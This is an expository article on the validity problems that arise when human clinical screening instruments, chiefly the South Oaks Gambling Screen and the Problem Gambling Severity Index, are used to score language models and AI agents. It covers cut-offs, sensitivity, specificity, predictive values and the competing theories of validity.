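# Validity problems when human clinical screening instruments are applied to AI agents

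## Clinical screens, validity, and their use on AI models

A clinical screening instrument, or screen, is a short set of questions whose total score flags people who may have a disorder, so that a clinician can examine them further. Screens exist for depression, anxiety, harmful drinking, problem gambling and many other conditions. A nurse can hand one out in a waiting room, and a survey firm can give one to thousands of people by telephone, whereas a full clinical interview takes a trained person's time for each respondent. In the past few years, researchers have begun to give these questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other researchers use clinicians' diagnostic criteria to score how a model behaves, for example in a betting game. Some of these researchers describe the models as anxious, depressed or addicted to gambling.

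A description like that is justified only if the score means roughly the same thing for a model as for a person. Psychologists treat this as a problem of validity, but they disagree about what validity is. The disagreement matters in practice for AI because one school can accept a score that another considers worthless.

### How a screen works

A hypothetical gambling screen has four statements. Respondents rate how often each was true of them in the past year, from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always).

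1. I bet more than I could afford to lose.
2. I went back another day to win back money I had lost.
3. I hid my gambling from people close to me.
4. I stopped when I reached the limit I had set.

Agreement with statements 1 to 3 counts towards a gambling problem, so these items are forward-keyed. Statement 4 is reverse-keyed because agreement counts against a problem. The scorer flips that answer before adding it to the total, so a 3 becomes a 0 and a 1 becomes a 2. Test builders include reverse-keyed items partly to catch respondents who agree with everything. Someone who answers 2, 2, 1 and 1 scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 out of 12. Real screens are longer (the Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine items and runs from 0 to 27), but the arithmetic is the same.

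The cut-off is the total at or above which a respondent counts as a likely case. To test a cut-off of, say, 6, researchers give the screen to a group of people and ask clinicians, who do not know the totals, to examine the same people. The clinicians' verdict is the reference diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people take part and the clinicians find a gambling disorder in 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 score 6 or more, the screen's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80 per cent. If 855 of the other 950 score below 6, its specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag, is 90 per cent. A lower cut-off would raise the sensitivity but reduce the specificity.

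With these figures, the screen flags 135 people, 95 of whom do not have the disorder. A clinic can accept this because everyone flagged then gets a proper examination. These false positives are a much bigger problem if people skip the examination and treat the total score as a diagnosis.

Sensitivity and specificity compare the total with something outside the questionnaire. Researchers also check how the items relate to one another. Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to different items rise and fall together across respondents, and its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

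alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose each of the four statements has a variance of 1 and, after flipping, every pair correlates at 0.5. The item variances add up to 4. The total has a variance of 10 (the four variances plus twice the six covariances of 0.5), so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10), or 0.8, which most researchers would accept. Now suppose the respondents give the same answers but the scorer forgets to flip statement 4. Its correlations with the other three statements become −0.5, so the six covariances add up to 0, the variance of the total drops to 4, and alpha falls to 0.

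Alpha also climbs with the number of items. Twenty items that correlate at only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83, higher than the four-item screen, although any two of them have little in common. A high alpha therefore does not show that the items reflect one thing. For that researchers turn to factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out the standard equation for one item, which in slightly altered notation reads:

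X = a + λξ + e

X is the answer, ξ (xi) is the respondent's level on the factor, a is a baseline, e is noise, and λ (lambda) is the factor loading, which is how strongly the answer moves with the factor. In standardised units, a single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each of the four statements would produce the correlations of 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

So far the factor is only a pattern in a table of correlations. Calling it "gambling severity" means interpreting it as a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Other interpretations may fit equally well. For example, the respondents may gamble about equally but differ in how willing they are to admit embarrassing things.

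The loadings and the cut-off are also specific to the people who supplied the data. Sühr and colleagues describe how a personality test is built. Its developers define the traits, write items for a target population (for example, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89), collect answers from a sample and fit the measurement model. They then replace poor items and repeat the process, usually holding back some data to avoid tailoring the test to one sample. They score individuals only after these steps, and only if those individuals come from the target population.

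### Two routes from the clinic to the model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to possible continuations of a passage. It answers a prompt, or input text, one word or part of a word at a time by drawing from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. Software describes a situation to the model, the model replies with an action, and the software carries out the action and reports the result. A slot machine game can run this way entirely in text, with the software reporting the balance and the outcome of each bet, and the model choosing whether to bet or quit.

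One way to apply a human instrument to such a model is to give it the questionnaire. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, did this with two personality questionnaires, though the same procedure can also be used with clinical screens. Their prompt listed the statements, gave each possible rating a code (such as H4 for "agree") and told the model to answer every statement. They collected 401 responses from each of three OpenAI models at varying temperatures, discarded replies that did not answer the items, and compared the rest with answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom. The average scores looked like findings about character. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the human sample on scales called Sadistic Cruelty and Entitlement Rage. GPT-4 Turbo chose "not at all like me" for every item about cruelty in all 401 runs.

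The models are long out of date, but the problem Peereboom and colleagues raise about the procedure still applies. It is unclear who the respondent is. Four hundred runs of one model might resemble a sample of four hundred people, since the training text came from many authors, or they might resemble one person filling in the form four hundred times. Factor analysis needs real differences between respondents, and no one can validate an instrument on a single person. Peereboom and colleagues treated the model as a population and said that this was an assumption.

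The other way is to score what a model does and ignore what it writes about itself. A researcher chooses an indicator for each diagnostic criterion of a disorder, an observable quantity that is supposed to be a sign of it. For the habit of returning to win back lost money, the indicator might be the share of losses after which an agent raises its bet. The researcher then adds or weights the indicators to form a composite index, as the betting experiments of 2025 did with three indicators.

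Scoring behaviour avoids a problem with questionnaires, where many clinical items refer to a life the model does not have, such as hiding gambling from family. But a behaviour chosen to indicate a clinical criterion may have other causes. An agent may raise its bet after a loss because the prompt tells it to reach a target balance, because its training text contains betting systems that double the stake, or because it has miscalculated the odds. Behavioural scoring also usually omits the parts of the diagnosis that concern distress, or damage to work and family, because nothing in the game corresponds to them.

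Neither route includes a reference diagnosis. No clinician can examine a language model and independently establish that it has a gambling disorder, so there are no confirmed diagnoses from which to calculate a screen's sensitivity or specificity for models. A model can score above the clinical cut-off, but that cut-off is meaningful for people because it was compared with clinical diagnoses. Nobody has made that comparison for models, and nobody currently knows how to make it.

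Sühr and colleagues compare giving a clinical screen to an AI model to strapping a heart-rate monitor onto a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but no one would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. They think that reading a model's scores as if they were a person's mistakes what kind of thing the model is. The comparison is a good argument against applying clinical labels to models, but a weaker one against using a model's betting score to predict how it will handle a purchasing budget, because a score with no human meaning may still be informative. The strength of this objection depends on how one defines validity.

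### Validity as a network of predictions

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. The familiar method was to correlate the test with a criterion, an outcome the tester cared about. This is enough for many purposes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test score predicts something that matters on the job.

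Validating a test against a criterion fails when no available criterion is good enough to define the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl give an example that applies directly to reference diagnoses. A psychologist wants to know whether a certain way of copying a figure indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient seems easy-going, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, in part because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sample of rigidity than copying a figure. The psychiatrist's rating and the test both rely on fallible samples of the same attribute, and the rating is the standard only by convention.

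Cronbach and Meehl replace the single criterion with a nomological network, a system of stated laws that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. They imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. But its scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and they are highest among patients with a diagnosed anxiety state. Anxiety is then the better explanation, because the scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, as they should if the test measured ambition.

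The absent correlations are as important to that argument as the strong ones. Cronbach and Meehl also distinguish internal consistency from validity. High correlations between items support the interpretation if the theory of the trait implies that its signs go together; otherwise, they may count against it. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. An investigator who responds by changing the theory has in effect redefined the construct and needs new data.

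Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, researchers would specify a "gambling severity" score's network of expected relationships to other behavior before the experiment. Models that score high on a slot machine should also chase losses at roulette and turn down a guaranteed sum to keep playing. Their scores should not just reflect how badly they multiply probabilities by payoffs, since "weak arithmetic" would then explain the data without any need for severity. The human network also includes debt, concealment and relapse after treatment, and most of these additional elements have no counterpart in a model. A researcher may drop them, but the result is a new construct under an old name, and the evidence gathered on human gamblers does not validate it.

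Scores can also easily match a small network of predicted correlations by accident. In people, Peereboom and colleagues found that a scale for honesty and humility correlated negatively with each of four dark traits, at between −0.33 and −0.57, as theory predicts. GPT-4 showed weaker negative correlations, between −0.22 and −0.24, while GPT-3.5 Turbo showed positive ones of about 0.4. Neither model's answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had enough shared variance to justify a factor analysis, so there was no sign of a common factor behind the average scores. The correlations alone might have suggested that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4 and invalid for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

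Validation can be weak in research on people too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a measure against a network of related constructs, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Some of the screens that AI researchers borrow may already have had gaps in the evidence for their validity in people.

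### Validity as support for an interpretation and its use

Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* redefined validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. On this view, a screen cannot be valid in itself, because its scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items.

Messick deliberately used "score" broadly to mean any summary of regularities in performance, including observed behaviour, and applied it to attributes of groups, objects and institutions as well as persons. A betting index for a language model fits that definition, so it could be valid, but it needs evidence of validity like any other score.

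He described two general ways an assessment can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, as when a gambling index includes only the size of the bets. Or it can be too broad, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. In one of his examples, some pupils score too high on a reading test because they already know the passage well. Language models are prone to this in a way few human respondents are, because a published questionnaire and its scoring key may have been in their training data.

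Messick then distinguished six aspects of validity. Applied to a gambling severity score for a model, they come to something like this:

| Aspect | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|
| Content | The indicators cover the important parts of gambling disorder, in reasonable proportion |
| Substantive | The model raises its bets in response to losses, and not because the prompt sets a target |
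| Structural | The rule for adding or weighting the indicators matches how the signs actually combine |
| Generalisability | The score holds up with other games, other wordings and other occasions |
| External | The score goes with other measures of loss-chasing and does not go with unrelated skills |
| Consequential | Harm that follows from using the score does not stem from a fault in the score |

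Some measurement specialists object to the last row because, as Messick acknowledged, they think social consequences overburden the concept of validity. He answered that values have always been part of what a score means and that his account only makes them explicit. He also held that a bad outcome makes the use of a score invalid only when it happens because the assessment left out something relevant or included something irrelevant. Suppose a bank keeps a model away from its trading desk because of a high gambling score. The bank's loss of a useful tool is not by itself evidence against the score, but it would be if the score was high only because the test prompt included an instruction to win as much as possible.

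On Messick's account, the evidence needed to support a score depends on how the score is used. A developer who compares two versions of an agent on the same betting game needs evidence that scores are stable across runs and have some link to the agent's later work. A journalist who cites the same score to report that AI can become addicted needs far more evidence. The account's weakness is that it makes validity an overall judgment on many kinds of evidence. A determined advocate can usually find some evidence of each kind, and it is hard to name a single result that would refute a claim of validity.

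### Validity as an attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought the discussion of validity had become too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other things may help a researcher find out whether a test is valid, but they do not make it valid. For example, a credit report may predict gambling problems rather well because debt goes with them, but it measures debt rather than the severity of anyone's gambling.

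They conclude, contrary to Cronbach and Meehl, that validation research should concentrate on how the attribute affects the answers, not on how it relates to other attributes. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues have since developed this causal idea in *Rethinking psychological measurement*. They contrast it with current guidelines that tie validity to whether interpretations are acceptable, including interpretations that go beyond measurement.

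This definition is strict when applied to a language model. A gambling screen is valid only if something in the model, or something that differs between models, deserves the name of gambling severity, and changing it would change the score. Reckless betting alone is not enough. Peereboom and colleagues adopt this definition and conclude that a mean score proves very little by itself, because a language model will always generate some response and a researcher can always average the responses.

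In one respect, though, the demand is easier to meet for a model than for a patient, because experimenters can disable parts of a model or overwrite its internal states and then see whether the betting changes. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires evidence from such interventions before anyone presents a model as an analogue of human mental processes. An internal state that reliably raises the bets would be a real cause of the score. Further experiments would be needed to establish whether that state was gambling severity or a tendency to stay in character as a gambler in a story about a casino.

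The strict definition also creates a problem for human screens. A clinician might reply that screens are useful even though nobody has isolated a single inner cause of gambling severity in people. "Severity" could be shorthand for a cluster of problems that feed on one another, with debt leading to secrecy and secrecy to more betting. If so, the total on a human gambling screen would not be a measurement of one underlying attribute under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, and a comparison between people and models would lack such a measurement for either group.

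### Three claims that a score can support

People can use a single clinical score to make several different claims about an AI model, and some of these claims need more evidence than others. Separating them makes much of the dispute over such scores easier to follow.

The weakest claim a researcher can make about a score is that it summarises the agent's outputs. For example, in 200 games with a given prompt, an agent raised its bet after 60 per cent of its losses. To defend this claim, the researcher has to report the model version, prompt and settings, record the bets correctly and play enough games for the percentage to be stable. The claim is compatible with all three accounts of validity because it doesn't refer to a hidden attribute. Problems tend to start when the researcher gives the 60 per cent a label such as "loss-chasing severity score", which readers will take for more than a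 count.

A stronger claim is that the score predicts behaviour in tasks that did not contribute to it. An agent that scores high in the betting game might also take larger risks with a procurement budget. As with the employer's block test, a researcher can establish this without any theory of what goes on inside the agent. But doing so requires new data, and language models' results often fail to carry over to apparently trivial variations of a task. Lin cites an experiment on false beliefs, in which a model has to work out what a character wrongly thinks is in a container. GPT-4 gave the right answer 97.5 per cent of the time in one version of the task. Its accuracy was zero when the experimenters placed the object *on* the box instead of *in* it, so the first score, though accurate for its own items, did not predict performance on the second set.

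The strongest claim is that the score measures the same attribute in models as in people. Readers take "the model is a problem gambler" to mean this, and researchers assume it when they plot models and patients on one axis. The claim requires at least measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of the attribute would have the same distribution of answers. Lin requires evidence of invariance for any direct comparison of human and model scores. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, the attribute must also exist in both people and models and produce their scores. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that a language model lacks a personality. But researchers can test whether the model of personality behind a questionnaire explains a language model's answers as well as it explains people's.

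Supporting one claim about a score does not establish another. An agent's betting score might predict its losses in simulated share trading because it overestimates small probabilities in both tasks. A company would then have good reason to use the score, but would have learned nothing about addiction. Lin describes a similar mistake in research on theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs to others), where some studies ascribe the ability to a model on evidence that would only justify using the model as a tool.

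Lin distinguishes four kinds of research, in which a model serves as a tool, the object of a behavioural description, a stand-in for human respondents or a model of human thinking. The boundaries differ slightly from the ones used here, but the rule is still that more ambitious claims need more evidence. The rule also applies when a screen developed for one group of people is used on another. Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone tested a chatbot, when they used total scores from the South Oaks Gambling Screen, a clinical instrument, to count problem gamblers in the general population.

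## The South Oaks Gambling Screen outside the clinic

The South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS) began as a way to find gamblers among patients whom a hospital was already treating for something else. The psychiatrist Sheila Blume took charge of adult addiction services at South Oaks Hospital in Amityville, New York, in 1983, and joined a project that the sociologist Henry Lesieur had already started there. In *Sometimes you're just lucky*, Blume (2004) recalls that without a simple test, it was hard to persuade colleagues that they had compulsive gamblers in their own caseloads. Standard diagnostic criteria were also new, as the American Psychiatric Association had first listed pathological gambling in 1980, in the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM-III).

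### What the screen asks

Lesieur and Blume (1987) based the twenty scored questions of the South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS) on the DSM-III criteria and developed them with 1,616 people. More than half (867) were patients with a diagnosis of pathological gambling or substance abuse. The rest were 384 students, 213 people from Gamblers Anonymous and 152 hospital staff. Lesieur and Blume compared patients' scores with the judgments of counsellors and family members, and chose a cutoff of 5 because it best limited both missed cases and false positives.

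Most of the questions are yes-or-no and cover a whole lifetime, such as whether the respondent has ever felt guilty about gambling, hidden betting slips from a spouse, or lost time from work because of gambling. The question about chasing losses is stricter. Respondents score a point only if they go back another day after most or all of their losses. Nine of the twenty points come from a list of places where the respondent found money to gamble or to pay gambling debts, such as household money, relatives, banks, credit cards and loan sharks. Borrowing from someone and not paying them back adds another point. A person who covered the losses from a single disastrous month with household money, a credit card, a bank loan, a loan from a brother and the sale of a car would score 5 from these sources alone.

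The score sheet labels a total of 5 or more "probable pathological gambler". In a hospital, that label gave a counsellor reason to question the patient further.

### The move into population surveys

Researchers used the screen outside the hospital before it was published. In *Fifteen years of problem gambling prevalence research*, Volberg (2004) describes how she and her colleagues surveyed New York State with it in 1986, using a copy from Lesieur, a consultant to their project. Legal gambling had expanded quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, and state governments setting up treatment services wanted to know how many residents might need them. No other questionnaire at the time used the new psychiatric criteria.

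By 2003, researchers had used the SOGS or one of its variants in population studies in more than 50 jurisdictions. Its popularity had become a reason to keep using it, because a state that wanted to compare its figures with its neighbours', or with its own from five years earlier, had to ask the same questions.

In most of these surveys, though, interviewers recorded people's answers by telephone, and nobody met with the respondents afterwards. The surveys then used the share of respondents who scored 5 or more as their estimate of prevalence, the proportion of the population with the disorder. Volberg observes that policy-makers and the media generally concentrate on that number.

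### Why the same cut-off fails where cases are rare

Culleton objected in 1989 that this procedure ignored how uncommon pathological gambling is. The argument needs only the two error rates of a screen and a little arithmetic. Let p be the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The screen correctly flags a share Se × p of the population. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the people who do not have the disorder, and they make up 1 − p of the population. The probability that a flagged person is a true case, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore:

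PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

Suppose a screen has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96. In a clinic where half of 1,000 patients have the disorder, it flags 475 of the 500 true cases and 20 of the 500 others, so 96 per cent of the people it flags are true cases. Among 10,000 members of the public, of whom 1 per cent have the disorder, the same questions, cut-off and error rates produce 95 flags from the 100 true cases and 396 from the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 491 flagged people, about 19 per cent, are true cases.

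| True prevalence | Share of people flagged | Share of flagged people who are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 13.1% | 73% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 56% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 19% |

A clinician cares most about the last column. A government planning treatment services would care about the middle one, because a survey that reports its raw count would show a true prevalence of 1 per cent as almost 5 per cent.

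In *Revising the South Oaks Gambling Screen in Different Settings*, Lesieur and Blume (1993) answered Culleton by recommending two-stage surveys, in which interviewers would check people who scored 5 or more and look for missed cases among those who scored 3 or 4. Their model was a 1991 New Zealand survey, in which Abbott and Volberg arranged interviews with 217 respondents two or three months after the telephone call. The interviewers confirmed the diagnosis in 18 (28 per cent) of the 65 people whose lifetime score had marked them as pathological gamblers. The proportion could well be lower in a cross-section of the country, since far fewer than 65 in 217 New Zealanders would score so high.

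### Specificity depends on the comparison group

The calculation above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the prevalence changes. With the SOGS they were not fixed either.

Stinchfield (2002) gave the screen to 327 people in treatment for gambling and 845 people from the general population. Gambino and Lesieur (2006), in *The South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS): A rebuttal to critics*, reanalysed his data by counting everyone in treatment as a case and everyone else as a non-case. A score of 5 or more flagged 98.5 per cent of the treatment group and 1.7 per cent of the general population group, a specificity of 98.3 per cent.

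Lucas, Granero and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking cutoff values for the South Oaks Gambling Screen*, examined 4,516 people who had sought treatment for gambling at a hospital in Barcelona. Psychologists interviewed them all, using the current manual, DSM-5, as the reference. At the same cut-off of 5, specificity was 36.5 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women.

The gap comes largely from differences between the non-cases. In Stinchfield's general sample, 84 per cent scored 0, and almost any screen can tell such people from gamblers in treatment. The 313 non-cases in Barcelona had all gone to a clinic about their gambling and had one to three symptoms, short of the four that DSM-5 requires. Many of them had presumably chased losses and borrowed money. A screen's specificity therefore depends on which people without the disorder it is tested on. The 1987 samples had the same weakness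 as Stinchfield's comparison, because members of Gamblers Anonymous and university students are near opposite extremes of gambling severity.

Goodie and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the South Oaks Gambling Screen With DSM-IV and DSM-5 Criteria*, studied 353 frequent gamblers from the community. SOGS totals correlated reasonably well (.66) with the number of diagnostic symptoms, but the cut-off of 5 produced 195 false positives, more than half the sample, and one false negative. Goodie and colleagues reported a false alarm rate of 81 per cent and proposed a cut-off of 8 for clinical screening and 10 for estimating prevalence.

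A correlation of .66 is compatible with errors on that scale because a correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. Adding five points to every total in the sample would leave the correlation at .66, but every respondent would then count as a probable pathological gambler. A correlation with another measure is therefore not enough to justify a cut-off.

Lucas and colleagues looked for better cut-offs that would still catch at least 80 per cent of cases, assuming that missing a case is worse than a false alarm. They arrived at 8 for men (sensitivity 82.9 per cent, specificity 86.2 per cent) and 7 for women (85.6 and 77.4 per cent). They also proposed cut-offs for severity, with 9 for men and 8 for women marking at least a moderate disorder and 10 marking a severe one in both sexes. The severity cut-offs are less reliable. Among men, specificity at 10 or more is only 56.7 per cent,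 so over two in five of those with milder problems would be labelled severe. The women's figures depend on very few people without the diagnosis (about 31, to judge from the percentages), and Lucas and colleagues call them tentative.

The best cut-off differed again in an older population. In *Presence of problematic and disordered gambling in older age*, it was 4 for disordered gambling, with a sensitivity of 92.3 per cent and a specificity of 98.6 per cent. That calculation weighted a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. A different weighting could have produced a different cut-off from the same answers, because choosing a cut-off always involves deciding which mistakes matter more.

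### Where the false positives came from

Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) thought many respondents had misunderstood the questions. They gave the SOGS by telephone to 60 people who had answered a newspaper advertisement, and 30 scored as pathological gamblers. When an interviewer went through it again in person and made sure each question was clear, the number fell to 23. The drop was larger among schoolchildren who took a version for adolescents. In the younger of two groups, the number fell from 30 out of 84 to 12.

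If misunderstanding caused the false positives, rewording the questions could reduce them. But people may report fewer problems for other reasons when they answer a questionnaire a second time, face to face. Thompson, Walker and colleagues (2005), in *Explaining the High False Positive Rate of the South Oaks Gambling Screen*, had clinical and non-clinical gamblers complete the SOGS with and without clarification. The explanations made no significant overall difference to the scores, and Thompson and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not responsible for the false positives. A few people could still have dropped below the cutoff, from 5 to 4, without changing the average much, but this seems unlikely to account for the 195 errors in the sample of Goodie and colleagues.

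The lifetime wording is more likely to explain part of the excess. Someone who ran up gambling debts at 22 and has not placed a bet since keeps the same score at 60. Noda, Kido and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of the choice of screening test when measuring the prevalence*, gave four questionnaires to the same 2,000 people in Japan. The lifetime SOGS put 10.3 per cent of them over its cut-off, compared with 3.8 per cent for a questionnaire based on DSM-5 that covered the past 12 months. The Problem Gambling Severity Index, which also covered 12 months, fell between them. Because the periods differ, the survey cannot separate the effect of the time frame from the effect of the questions. The SOGS figure also depends on the exact cut-off. Lowering it from 5 to 4 would have added 2.9 percentage points, which is three quarters of the DSM-5 figure.

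Some of the errors may also come from the reference diagnosis. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* describes how the 2013 edition of the manual lowered the threshold for a diagnosis from five criteria to four and dropped the criterion about illegal acts. Without any change in behavior, a gambler with a SOGS total of 6 and exactly four of the remaining criteria went from being a false positive under the old edition to a true positive under the new one.

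### Lesieur's defence

Lesieur was defending his own instrument when he and Gambino replied to the critics. Their view of validity was close to Messick's. On that view, the clinical origin of the SOGS was a reason to look for evidence from the general population, and they thought later studies had supplied it. They also stressed that they did not want the SOGS to replace other instruments, and recommended using it alongside a second test.

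Gambino and Lesieur addressed the criticism that too many questions concern borrowed money by comparing how often treated gamblers and the general population said yes to each item. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio. Chasing losses had a ratio of 57, because 80 per cent of treated gamblers and 1.4 per cent of the general sample reported it. Having borrowed money and not paid it back had a ratio of 520. Seven of the ten most discriminating questions concerned borrowing. Gambino and Lesieur saw a natural link between chasing and borrowing, since a person who chases losses needs money to do so.

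The ratios are less reliable than they look. The figure of 520 divides 52 per cent by 0.1 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of 845 people is one person. A strong item also does not justify adding up nine similar ones. A bank loan, a cash advance on a credit card and the sale of a car may all follow from the same bad month, so the second and third points would add much less information than the first. Even with a high ratio, false positives can outnumber true ones when the disorder is rare. Gambino and Lesieur's figures for a total of 5 or more give a ratio of about 58. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, the odds of having the disorder are 1 to 99 before the test, and multiplying them by 58 raises the probability to only 37 per cent, so the other 63 per cent of people flagged would be false positives.

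They also argued that critics paid too much attention to raw prevalence. Suppose the SOGS gives rates of 4 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women, while DSM-IV (1994) gives 2 and 1 per cent. The rate for men is twice the rate for women on both instruments, so a researcher looking for risk factors would reach the same conclusion with either. This works if the SOGS inflates every group's rate in the same proportion. But false positives usually add a similar amount to each group's rate, because they come from the large number of people without the disorder. With the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.96 used earlier, true rates of 2 and 1 per cent would appear as 5.8 and 4.9 per cent. The ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.2, hiding most of the relative difference between men and women.

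Gambino and Lesieur's most general argument was that gambling research has no gold standard. A committee of experts wrote the DSM criteria, later committees changed them, and nobody has shown that the people DSM-IV counts as cases are more truly pathological gamblers than those the SOGS counts. A disagreement between the two is therefore not necessarily an error by the SOGS. This argument is fair, and Cronbach and Meehl made a similar one about psychiatrists' ratings, but it also weakens the defence of the SOGS. Without an accepted standard, nobody can calculate the screen's true sensitivity, and Gambino and Lesieur had to use enrolment in treatment as a substitute for the disorder.

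### When false positives cancel out

Gambino (1997) argued that false positives are necessary but not sufficient for a survey to overestimate prevalence, because the survey also misses some true cases. If it misses as many people as it wrongly flags, its prevalence estimate is correct even though it misclassifies many individuals.

The rate that a survey reports, A, is the sum of the correct and the false positives:

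A = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (A + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with a true prevalence of 1 per cent, the survey estimate was 4.91 per cent. The correction gives (0.0491 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0091 / 0.91 = 0.01, the true prevalence.

In the New Zealand interviews, the screen's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. Abbott and Volberg used a version of the SOGS that asked about the past six months, and it marked 26 of the 217 people as pathological gamblers. Interviewers confirmed 10 of the 26 and found 11 more cases among people with lower scores, for a total of 21. The screen was wrong about most of the people it flagged, but its count was fairly close to the interviewers' count. This agreement applies only to those 217 people. People with low scores make up a much larger share of the full population, so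 the two kinds of error would have different weights there.

Gambino's argument shows that a high rate of false positives does not by itself prove that a survey overestimates prevalence, but it does not show that the SOGS estimates were accurate. False positives and false negatives cancel out only when (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) equals (1 − Se) × p. With a prevalence of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 80 per cent, this requires a specificity of 99.8 per cent. With the 95 per cent sensitivity and 96 per cent specificity from the earlier example, the errors cancel out only when about 44 per cent of the population has the disorder, and the survey overestimates prevalence whenever the true figure is lower.

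The correction is also sensitive to small errors in specificity. With the same reported 4.91 per cent, assuming a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.96 doubles the corrected prevalence to 2.1 per cent. Assuming 0.95 gives a slightly negative prevalence, which is impossible. Specificity in the SOGS studies ranged from below 0.30 to 0.98 at the same cut-off, so a researcher who takes a figure from someone else's sample can get a very different prevalence. The safest way to estimate specificity is to conduct follow-up interviews with people from the survey itself, as Lesieur and Blume had recommended.

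### Cut-offs for language models

Nobody can run those interviews on a language model, so researchers have no error rates to put into the correction formula.

Prevalence is also poorly defined for models. A survey of New York samples the adults who live there, but it is unclear what the equivalent population of models would be. It could be all models on sale, all versions of one model, or all the conversations a model has in a week. Suppose one laboratory runs a betting game 1,000 times with a prompt that urges the model to recover its losses, and another runs it 1,000 times without that prompt. They may find very different shares of runs above a cut-off. Neither share is a base rate, because each laboratory decided what went into its sample.

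Human gambling research lacks a gold standard, as Gambino and Lesieur argue, but it has imperfect substitutes. People seek treatment, spouses and counsellors describe what they have seen, and creditors have records. These sources are partly independent of the questionnaire, so researchers would have reason to doubt a screen whose results conflicted with all of them. Even if the human diagnosis is only a convention, then, that is weak grounds for adopting another convention for models. A developer could try to build a substitute by training some copies of a model to bet compulsively and others to bet with care, and then choosing the cut-off that best separates the two groups. This would repeat the comparison of Gamblers Anonymous members with students in a more extreme form. The cut-off would detect the training, and would be of little use for an ordinary model with a middling score.

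There is also no reason to expect the human cut-off to be roughly right for models. Even for people answering the same twenty questions, researchers have recommended cut-offs from 4 to 10, depending on the respondents' age and sex, the reference diagnosis and the purpose of the screening. A language model differs from any of those respondents much more than they differ from one another, and nobody knows whether its scores would be too high or too low. The same problem applies to the anxiety cut-offs that some researchers have used on chatbots.

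A developer can still set a useful threshold by using the score to predict an observable outcome, such as whether an agent overspends a budget, instead of a diagnosis. Sensitivity and specificity then have definite values, at least for the agents and tasks in the test. But if the outcome is rare, most of the flagged agents can still be false positives. If one agent in a hundred overspends, a betting score with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96 will produce about four false positives for every five agents flagged.

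## What a single Problem Gambling Severity Index total means

Jackie Ferris and Harold Wynne designed the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) to count gambling problems in the general population, a purpose for which the SOGS had gradually come to be used. They published it in 2001 as the scored part of a longer questionnaire, the Canadian Problem Gambling Index. According to *Disordered gambling, or dependence and consequences* (James, Tillsley and colleagues, 2024), the PGSI is now the most widely used measure of problem gambling in the world.

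### How Ferris and Wynne built it

The PGSI has nine questions about the past 12 months. Respondents answer "never" (0), "sometimes" (1), "most of the time" (2) or "almost always" (3), and the total runs from 0 to 27. Ferris and Wynne classified respondents with a total of 0 as non-problem gamblers, those with 1 or 2 as low-risk, those with 3 to 7 as moderate-risk, and those with 8 or more as problem gamblers.

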